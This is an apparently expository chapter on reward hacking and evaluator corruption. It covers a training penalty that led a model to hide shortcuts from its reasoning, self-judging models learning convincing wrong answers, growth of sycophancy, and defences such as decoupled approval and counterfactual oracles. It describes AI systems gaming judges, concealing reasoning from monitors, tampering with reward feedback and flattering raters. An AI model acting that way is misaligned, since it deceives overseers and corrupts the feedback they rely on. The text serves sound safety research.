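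Keeping the policy's reasoning out of its score also helps keep shortcuts visible in that reasoning. Google discovered this when it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During the run, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with them became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

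If the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The penalty could do this even if the model had no intent to hide anything, because it made reasoning that mentioned shortcuts score worse than reasoning that left them out.

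Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem can arise when a monitor examines the final work. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a model penalized for one detectable way of cheating on arithmetic puzzles switched to an undetected one in about 26% of its attempts.

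## Models that judge and critique their own answers

A developer can also have the policy judge its own work. This saves the cost of raters and a second model, and the judge may become more capable as the policy does. But any training update to the policy's weights can also change the standards it uses to judge itself.

In critique and revision, the model rewrites its own answer, and developers train it to imitate the rewrite. In self-rewarding training, the model scores several of its own answers, and training reinforces answers based on those scores. Some large training runs now use both methods.

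### Critique and revision against written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers and used them first to generate training text. They gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to elicit harm, then used automated prompts to have it criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, criticized this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against it. The researchers collected four such revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a model to imitate them.

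This stage involves no score, so the model has no reward to game. But it is trained on its own revised answers, so it also learns any harm it failed to notice and remove. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique.

Revision is less reliable for correcting mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites evidence that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It also describes a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

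Constitutional AI then used reinforcement learning, in which a separate feedback model, not the policy, chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle. The feedback model usually had no assistant training. Bai and colleagues combined its choices with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on both, and optimized the policy against it. The preference model stayed fixed, and the policy could exploit its errors, as with any frozen reward model. Overtrained policies responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies.

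### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers out of 5. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times. They averaged the scores and used the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

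The judge stayed fixed while the model trained on each batch of pairs, then changed before the next batch. GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates in the table.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
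| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The judge became slightly better at ranking answers, so training that changes a judge does not necessarily make it worse. However, the researchers tested it on human-written answers, which had not been optimized to score well with it. A judge can get better at ranking those and still miss flaws in its own answers. The longer answers may also explain part of the higher win rate, since judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The researchers also preferred the later models in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, however, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method leads to reward hacking.

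### Self-judgment in current training

When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude also critiques and revises its own responses during training. If the version that ranks the responses stays fixed while its successor trains, the judge changes only between versions, as when a developer refreshes a preference dataset between releases.

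Other systems use one model in both roles during a run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes SSR-Zero, a translation system in which the same model alternates between translating and judging. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, a copy of the policy compares the policy's lines of reasoning in pairs. The average result of these comparisons is added to a reward for the final answer:

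total reward = outcome reward + α · self-critique reward

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a self-critique reward between 0 and 1 is added with weight α. If α is below 1, a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one, however highly the judge rates its reasoning. The judge can still give a high score to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

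In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes grading criteria before it answers, and part of its reward depends on meeting them. This is evaluator change within a single output, because the criteria alter how the evaluator grades the answer that follows. The model could raise this part of its reward by setting a few trivial criteria, so *Think-with-Rubrics* also rewards it for meeting an independent set.

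### Two routes through the same weights

When the policy and the judge share weights, a model can influence its own feedback in two ways. The judge may accept a mistake because the answer is persuasive, which is evaluator error. Training on that answer then changes the shared weights and therefore the judge's verdicts on later answers, which is evaluator change.

Suppose a model judges its own answers and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. Training reinforces the accepted ones and makes the model's mistakes more convincing, so the original model would now accept 80% of them. Training also makes this style of reasoning more familiar to the model, so the updated model accepts 90%. In this example, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge would prevent the last 10 points of the increase but not the first 20.

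The standard update rewards an answer only for its current score, so any change in the judge is a side effect. It may even be an improvement, as Yuan and colleagues' results suggest. But if a developer chose among versions of a model by their self-assigned scores, the choice would favor lenient judges. Training can also reinforce leniency directly if the grade is part of the output it rewards, as in Africa and Ting's experiment on self-grading. Yuan and colleagues' DPO pairs contained only answers, not grades.

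### Higher scores without more correct answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a model's approval of its own answers keeps pace with their correctness. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct solution, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

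Zhou also compared the model's final answers with the known solutions to 1,319 separate test questions. The judge had no access to these solutions, and training did not use them. Over two iterations, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. In five-iteration runs, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained roughly flat.

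The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. They were cleanly structured but contained arithmetic errors. As in Wang's study, a reader could catch these errors only by checking the calculations.

One model served as both policy and judge, so the judge's weights could change along with the policy's. To isolate the effect of the answers, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 test questions, its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14-billion-parameter model. More convincing answers were therefore enough to produce most of the effect. Zhou did not measure how much the changes in the judge's weights added, but the frozen judge's false-positive rate was already too high to rise much further.

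A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. When the judge supplied the reward, its pass rate rose by 0.14 in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat. This shows that the judge's reward, not DPO itself, inflated the pass rate. The control's small gain also shows that this training could teach the model little mathematics even with perfect labels, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence about the judge than the rising pass rate.

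With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five runs, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no increase. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Other judges and ensembles

A different model might catch the errors. Zhou had other models judge the Qwen3-4B policy's answers, without training any of them. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate and its *discrimination*, the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a discrimination of 0. The ensemble accepted an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all did. The figures come from the run with the smallest increase in the ensemble's errors.

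| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Ensemble of three | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

The errors transferred to every judge, but more strongly to the larger models in the same family as the policy than to Llama. Llama also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones because it accepted fewer right answers, about 65% after training compared with about 75% before.

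The ensemble accepted 55% of wrong answers after training in this run and 65% on average over three runs. Zhou explains the failure by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If s is plausibility and qᵢ(s) is the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility, then

ensemble's false-positive rate = average of [ q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ]

This average is at least as large as the product of the three separate false-positive rates, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers.

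Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Both judges accept the same wrong answer 41% of the time (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²), compared with 25% if their mistakes were independent. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate at which both accept rises to 81%.

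Zhou proves that, under this model, a voting rule cannot reliably reject highly plausible errors if an extra vote for an answer can never hurt its chances. The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same signal, which is an approximation but is consistent with the data. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes were independent.

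Training the policy with the ensemble's approval as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted from 41% to 73%. The policy learned errors that were also accepted by Qwen3-14B, a judge that had no part in the reward, whose acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 56% to 85%.

### How large the gap can become

Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate is

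p = A · (1 − FNR) + (1 − A) · FPR

Subtracting A gives the gap between the pass rate and accuracy:

p − A = (1 − A) · FPR − A · FNR ≤ 1 − A

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. With an accuracy of 0.20, it cannot exceed 0.80, and Zhou observed about 0.74.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it must hold for any judge because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Predicting that the gap will stay below 1 minus the policy's accuracy before training would be falsifiable. This prediction assumes that training does not reduce accuracy, which was true in Zhou's runs but not in Wang's. In Wang's worst run, the gap reached 98 points, exceeding the 67-point limit implied by the policy's initial accuracy.

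Zhou's main experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy return a short structured answer with its usual reasoning turned off. This left many more wrong answers for training to make convincing. With reasoning, accuracy began between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The smallest gap, 0.086, came from a single run on a variant of the math problems, where the limit on the gap was 0.164. Even there, the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers after training. Reasoning reduced the gap mainly because the policy made fewer errors.

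A reasoning model can still overrate its own answers on a task that is hard for it. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with full reasoning and then judge them. When it chose among 16 programs per problem, the gap between its approval of the chosen program and that program's success on hidden tests grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved selection without training, but it shows that a large gap can arise without artificially suppressing the model's reasoning.

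### Committing to an answer first

Asking the judge to check more carefully did not stop it from accepting wrong answers. When Zhou instructed the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve each problem itself and reject the candidate answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, with the candidate still in view, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. Hiding the candidate until the judge had finished its own answer worked about equally well, and in that setup the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

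To see why this works, let a be the candidate's answer and S the judge's own. If a is wrong, the judge can accept it only by reaching the same wrong answer, so

FPR = Pr( S = a | a is wrong ) ≤ Pr( S is wrong | a is wrong ) = 1 − solve accuracy

The solve accuracy here is the judge's accuracy on problems the policy got wrong. Independence matters because it lets a developer measure this accuracy without showing the judge any candidates and still rely on the result when the judge does see them. With a solve accuracy of 0.93, the false-positive rate should be at most 0.07. The observed rate was lower because the judge's mistakes rarely matched the policy's.

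The judge that Zhou had merely told to solve the problem exceeded this limit by about 0.65, so its verdicts depended on the candidate. Zhou calls this influence *anchoring*. If the judge did solve the problem before comparing answers, the excess means that at least 1.2 bits of information passed from the candidate into its solution. Alternatively, it may have skipped the calculation and approved the answer.

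Zhou also used the independent judge to supply the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so training did not reward convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

The experiment favors the fix because Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, where Zhou had suppressed its reasoning. Normally, a model that judges itself has the same abilities in both roles and may repeat its own mistakes. If it solves 90% of all problems but only half of those the policy gets wrong, its false-positive rate could be as high as 50%, not 10%. The added reasoning could also account for some of the improvement that Zhou attributes to committing first. In the Gemma experiment, the independent solver could use up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning, while the ordinary judge had 256.

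On the programming task, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. But the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which usually got the problems wrong.

The method therefore needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that software can match exactly. It does not work for essays, personal advice or business plans, which have many good answers. A judge could write its own plan for the shop owner in the earlier example, but the policy might write a different plan that is just as good. Flattery is also hard to distinguish from help in these tasks. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to grading criteria or executable tests instead, but has not tested this on open-ended tasks.

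### What the guarantees of stability cover

Zhou's results seem to conflict with a mathematical argument that self-rewarding training is stable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

The model thus earns more for answers it already considers likely. Fu and colleagues measure its initial uncertainty by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. After T rounds with n comparisons each, the share of prompts where the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by

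[ 1 / (γ · δ · √n) ] · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the initial uncertainty soon stops mattering. The remaining term shrinks as n grows.

The proof assumes that the set of models that training can produce includes the best solution to each round's training problem. It also assumes that the top answer has a probability of at least c > 0 and a log-probability at least γ above the runner-up's. Because both of these last conditions must hold in every round, the proof partly assumes the stability it is meant to explain.

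The guarantee is about the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. Under the exact solution used for DPO, with a KL penalty coefficient of 1, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The wrong answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This is stable by Fu and colleagues' measure, even though the model has become more certain of a mistake. The theorem therefore does not contradict Zhou's results. It also does not directly cover Yuan and colleagues' method, in which the reward is a written score instead of a log-probability.

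### Whether repeated self-training amplifies traits

A small bias could also grow each time a model trains on its own outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They trained a model to show a trait, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

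When each new model started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. Amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents. It was also rare in the chat experiments, where it often depended on small details. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create the trait but faded when they used 26. Amplification was less fragile for sycophancy, which grew again in 5 of 10 attempts when the researchers repeated one case with the same starting model but different random choices. In the same test, superstitious optimism grew again in none of 10 attempts. Neither trait grew again when they also retrained the starting model.

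Imitation doesn't push a model's traits beyond its predecessor's, but preference training can. In the DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original weights each time mostly prevented this. The earlier calculation of sycophancy across releases shows the same compounding. If each release instead started from the original model with the same reward, the share of answers endorsing the false belief would stay at 54%.

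Amplification often made the text worse. Some chat models ended up producing almost nothing but emojis, which a developer would notice. DPO models' sentences became much shorter but stayed more coherent, so these models could become considerably more biased while still appearing to work.

No model judged the answers in these experiments. The DPO runs always counted the newest model's answer as the winner, and they did not include sycophancy. Their relevance to self-judging depends on whether a judge would consistently favor the trait. Yuan and colleagues' models continued from the previous weights, as in the runs where traits grew, but both answers in each pair came from the same model. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so their results may not carry over to large training runs.

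Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the direction of change depends on the behavior. They gave models one of four faults and then trained them with seven methods that make a model more consistent with itself, including self-revision. This generally reduced reward hacking and broad misalignment but increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These figures count changes of any size, while Roe and colleagues counted only large increases, so the two results are compatible.

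Part of the difference comes from how a method selects answers. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it keeps the best of three by its own score. The share rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, if sycophantic answers always score higher, and falls to 0.3³, or about 3%, if they always score lower. In their experiments, though, training on the model's own text without selection explained much of the reduction in other faults, while selection and revision contributed to the growth in sycophancy. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' method, their version of self-rewarding attached a score to a single answer and trained on both, without using the score to choose between answers.

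Restarting from the original weights can limit a bias that builds up over many cycles, but it does not make the judge more accurate. In Zhou's experiment, the policy learned to produce convincing errors within two iterations, and the original model accepted most of them.

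## Decoupled approval, in which the rated action is not the action taken

Freezing a judge or restarting from old weights limits how far an evaluator can drift, but training still scores each output on feedback that arrives after the output has had its effect. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed having an agent draw two actions from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training changes only the probability of the rated action. Under one assumption about how feedback gets corrupted, the agent gains nothing by tampering with that feedback.

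In *decoupled approval*, an agent learns from a supervisor's rating of an action other than the one it has just carried out. This rating, called approval, applies to a single action and takes that action's expected consequences into account.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). The world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, through a channel that nothing in the world can disturb. Kumar and colleagues drop this last assumption in the *corrupt feedback MDP*, which they write as

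(S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c)

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, p gives the probability of each starting state, f gives the probability of each next state, and γ is the weight on later rewards. The true reward function r defines the task and is used only to evaluate the agent. K is the set of questions, or *queries*, that the agent may ask its supervisor, and D is the set of possible answers. The corruption function c determines what happens to an answer before it reaches the agent.

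At time t the agent takes an action A_t in state S_t and submits a query K_t. Then

true feedback: D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t)

observed feedback: D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})

The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, for example by asking for ratings instead of demonstrations. The agent learns only from the observed feedback. An action can alter the feedback that arrives in the same step, because the action helps determine the new state and c depends on that state.

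Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that can move a mouse cursor or send text to an application. The state includes the user's state of mind. The corruption function is the difference between what the user reports and what the user would ideally prefer, before any manipulation. It therefore covers both record corruption and evaluator change. It does not cover ordinary evaluator error, because Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor's true approval ranks actions correctly.

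### One step of the algorithm

With approval feedback, each query is a possible action, and δ(s, k) is the supervisor's approval of action k in state s. Because this rating already accounts for later consequences, the agent optimizes it myopically (γ = 0), so it is not rewarded for creating a chance to tamper later. The agent could still raise its rating by tampering in the current step, and decoupling is meant to prevent that.

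The simpler of the two algorithms, decoupled approval policy gradients (DA-PG), adjusts the policy's parameters θ by repeating five steps:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Sample an action a from the policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
4. Receive the possibly corrupted approval of the query, d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
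5. Update the parameters: θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π_θ(k | s).

In the last step, α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the change in parameters that makes k more likely. A rating of 3 moves the parameters three times as far in that direction as a rating of 1. The action a does not appear in the update. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, so that k = a, the algorithm would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

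Decoupled approval lets the agent act immediately and the supervisor respond later. A more obvious safeguard is to describe every action to the supervisor and wait for a rating before carrying it out, so that the action can't corrupt its own rating. Uesato and colleagues use this idea to explain their method but consider it impractical, since a person would have to respond before each step.

### Why a uniform bonus cancels

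The proof assumes that corruption is *additive and query-independent*:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_{s′}

Tampering may add any amount to the feedback, and the amount may depend on the state, but it must be the same whichever action the supervisor is rating. Leaving out the learning rate, the average update is then

E[ δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ c_{s′} ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ]

The second term splits into a product because the agent samples a and k independently. The action a influences the new state and so the bonus, while k determines the gradient. The average gradient is zero:

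Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and only the first term remains. That term equals the average update the agent would receive without corruption. When k = a, the bonus and the gradient depend on the same action, so the expectation of their product no longer factors, and training favors whichever action brings the largest bonus.

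An example in Uesato and colleagues' appendix has two actions, which we can think of as working and pressing a button. Working has an approval of 1. Pressing has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives.

| Action taken | Action rated | True approval | Bonus | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Work | 1 | 10 | 11 |
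| Press | Press | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Standard training uses only the rows in which the two actions match, so it compares a rating of 1 for working with 10 for pressing, and the agent learns to press. Under decoupled approval, all four rows occur equally often if the policy chooses each action half the time. Ratings then average 6 for working and 5 for pressing. The button adds 5 to both averages, which preserves the true difference of 1. If the agent presses with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, so the difference is still 1 however often the agent presses.

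The bonus cancels only on average. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of working. With equal probabilities and a learning rate of 1, the four rows change it by +0.5, 0, +5.5 and −5. The average is +0.25, the same as without the button, whereas standard training would average −2.25. But the individual changes are so large that it takes about 880 of them, instead of 4, for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Subtracting a baseline from the ratings or pressing the button less often would reduce this noise.

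The result also covers only the direction of each update. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update never lowers expected approval. They cannot prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, because policy-gradient training may settle on a worse one even with perfect feedback.

### A correlation that Q-learning must remove

The second algorithm, decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL), stores an estimate Q(s, k) of the approval for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sampling the action and the query independently is not enough here, because both depend on the policy, which changes during training.

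Suppose the agent spends half its time in a phase where it presses the button 90% of the time, and half in a phase where it presses 10% of the time. Ratings of working average 10 in the first phase and 2 in the second, while ratings of pressing average 9 and 1, so working leads by 1 in both. But the agent collects 90% of its ratings of pressing in the first phase, when the button is inflating nearly all ratings, and 90% of its ratings of working in the second, when the button is rarely pressed. Over both phases combined, ratings of pressing therefore average 8.2 and ratings of working only 2.8.

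DA-QL corrects for this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of making that query, a technique called importance sampling. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages return to 6 and 5. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction and a finite set of states and actions, the difference between any two estimates in the same state converges to the true difference in approval. They ran their two-action example 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected algorithm favored the work action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none for Q-learning without decoupling.

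The uncorrected version fails even though the executed action never raises its own rating. A designer who checked only whether an action could influence its own feedback within a step would miss the problem.

### Tampering that raises its own rating

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption of a uniform bonus is too strong for many real settings. It fails when some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that they raise the observed feedback specifically for queries about themselves. The table gives the average ratings under decoupled approval for three kinds of button, when the agent presses it with probability p.

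| Effect of pressing | Ratings of working | Ratings of pressing | Lead for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | 1 + 10p | 10p | 1 |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | 1 − p |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of pressing | 1 | 10p | 1 − 10p |

A button that overwrites every rating breaks the assumption but does limited harm. It destroys information, so the agent learns more slowly the more often it presses, but working still has a higher average rating than pressing unless the agent always presses. The self-aggrandizing button is worse because once the agent presses more than 10% of the time, pressing has the higher average rating. Training then makes pressing more common, which raises its average further.

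Decoupling still helps here, because standard training would compare 10 with 1 and reinforce pressing however rare it was. But the protection weakens as the tampering grows more powerful. If the bonus were 1,000, training would start to favor pressing at a probability of just 0.001. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could hold with high probability if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but leave the proof to future work.

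A policy that starts below the threshold is not necessarily safe, because a single coincidence can push it over. Suppose the agent presses the button 5% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1. The agent will both press the button and ask about pressing once every 400 steps on average. If that happens early, the resulting rating of 10 raises the probability of pressing from 5% to about 12%.

Changes in people are often self-aggrandizing. In the earlier example, flattery made the shop owner rate flattery at 10 instead of 5 and accuracy at 4 instead of 8. If it had put him in a good mood and raised all his ratings by 2, the effect would have canceled. If the change lasts for one rating and the assistant flatters him with probability q, then under decoupled approval flattery averages 5 + 5q and accuracy 8 − 4q, so flattery is rated higher on average once q exceeds one third. If the change is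 permanent, his later ratings favor flattery whatever the assistant does next. Decoupled approval therefore suits a corrupted log better than a corrupted rater, and even a log is safe only if the corruption affects all entries alike.

An agent may also tamper by chance while exploring. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, points out in the *Alignment Newsletter* that decoupled approval avoids reinforcing the tampering but does not undo it. That is acceptable if each act does little harm, but not if one act permanently rewrites the source code of the reward function. Shah adds that an agent that reasons about its actions, instead of learning only by trial and error, might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

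### Corrupted rewards, approval and counterfactual oracles

Some assumption about corruption is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one.

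If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret is the true reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption reverses the change. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

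Standard agents have a further handicap, because they learn a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward they observe there is falsely high, no other observation ever contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about states it is not in. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. A standard agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possible reward functions, the one in which both observations are false. If the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and both times sees 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, those values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

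If at most q states are corrupt, an agent that can observe a state's reward from more than 2q states can learn the true reward by majority vote. With three corrupt states, observations from seven states are enough, since at least four will be correct. A single observation from a state known to be safe is also enough.

Everitt and colleagues' agent receives feedback about a randomly chosen state. Uesato and colleagues instead ask about actions the policy might take in its current state, which concentrates the supervisor's effort on situations the agent meets. They take this idea from *approval-directed agents*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent picks the action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly, rather than pursuing an outcome by whatever means work. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version in which the agent carries out nearly all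 its proposals without a rating. In a small random share of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal with an alternative, and a human operator then scores both. The learners receive informative scores only in these cases, so they choose as if their proposals will be scored.

A *counterfactual oracle* separates influence from feedback more completely. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an AI system that only answers questions but might use its answers to manipulate people. Occasionally an *erasure event* E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome F and scores the answer o. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets nothing for it. The reward is

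R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², under which the best answer is the expected value of F. The oracle maximizes its reward by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 invented companies whose profits respond to forecasts. When people see the forecast, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly that (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if its forecasts weren't published. Its published forecasts stayed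 inaccurate, because publishing them changed the profits.

Unlike decoupled approval, this design does not need corruption to be uniform. During an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so even an answer that would raise only its own score cannot influence anyone. The automatic scoring system must still be secure, and erasures must be real. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and acting on its answer, the first oracle's best forecast includes the effects of that answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

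Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies the same principle to ordinary machine learning. After the model makes a decision, a random choice determines whether that case is labeled and added to the training data. If the model can't predict the choice, it can't behave well only in the cases it will be trained on. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* adds that the label must come from a process the model's output can't influence.

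### Judging actions that never happen

Decoupled approval shifts much of the work from the agent to the supervisor, who must imagine the result of a queried action instead of looking at the result of one the agent has carried out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder. The difficulty depends on what counts as an action. People can sensibly judge whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but not whether it should send a certain current to a motor. Larger actions are easier to rate, but they leave more room for tampering within a single action. Uesato and colleagues suggest that AI assistance or debate could help supervisors, though this would bring back judges that models can fool.

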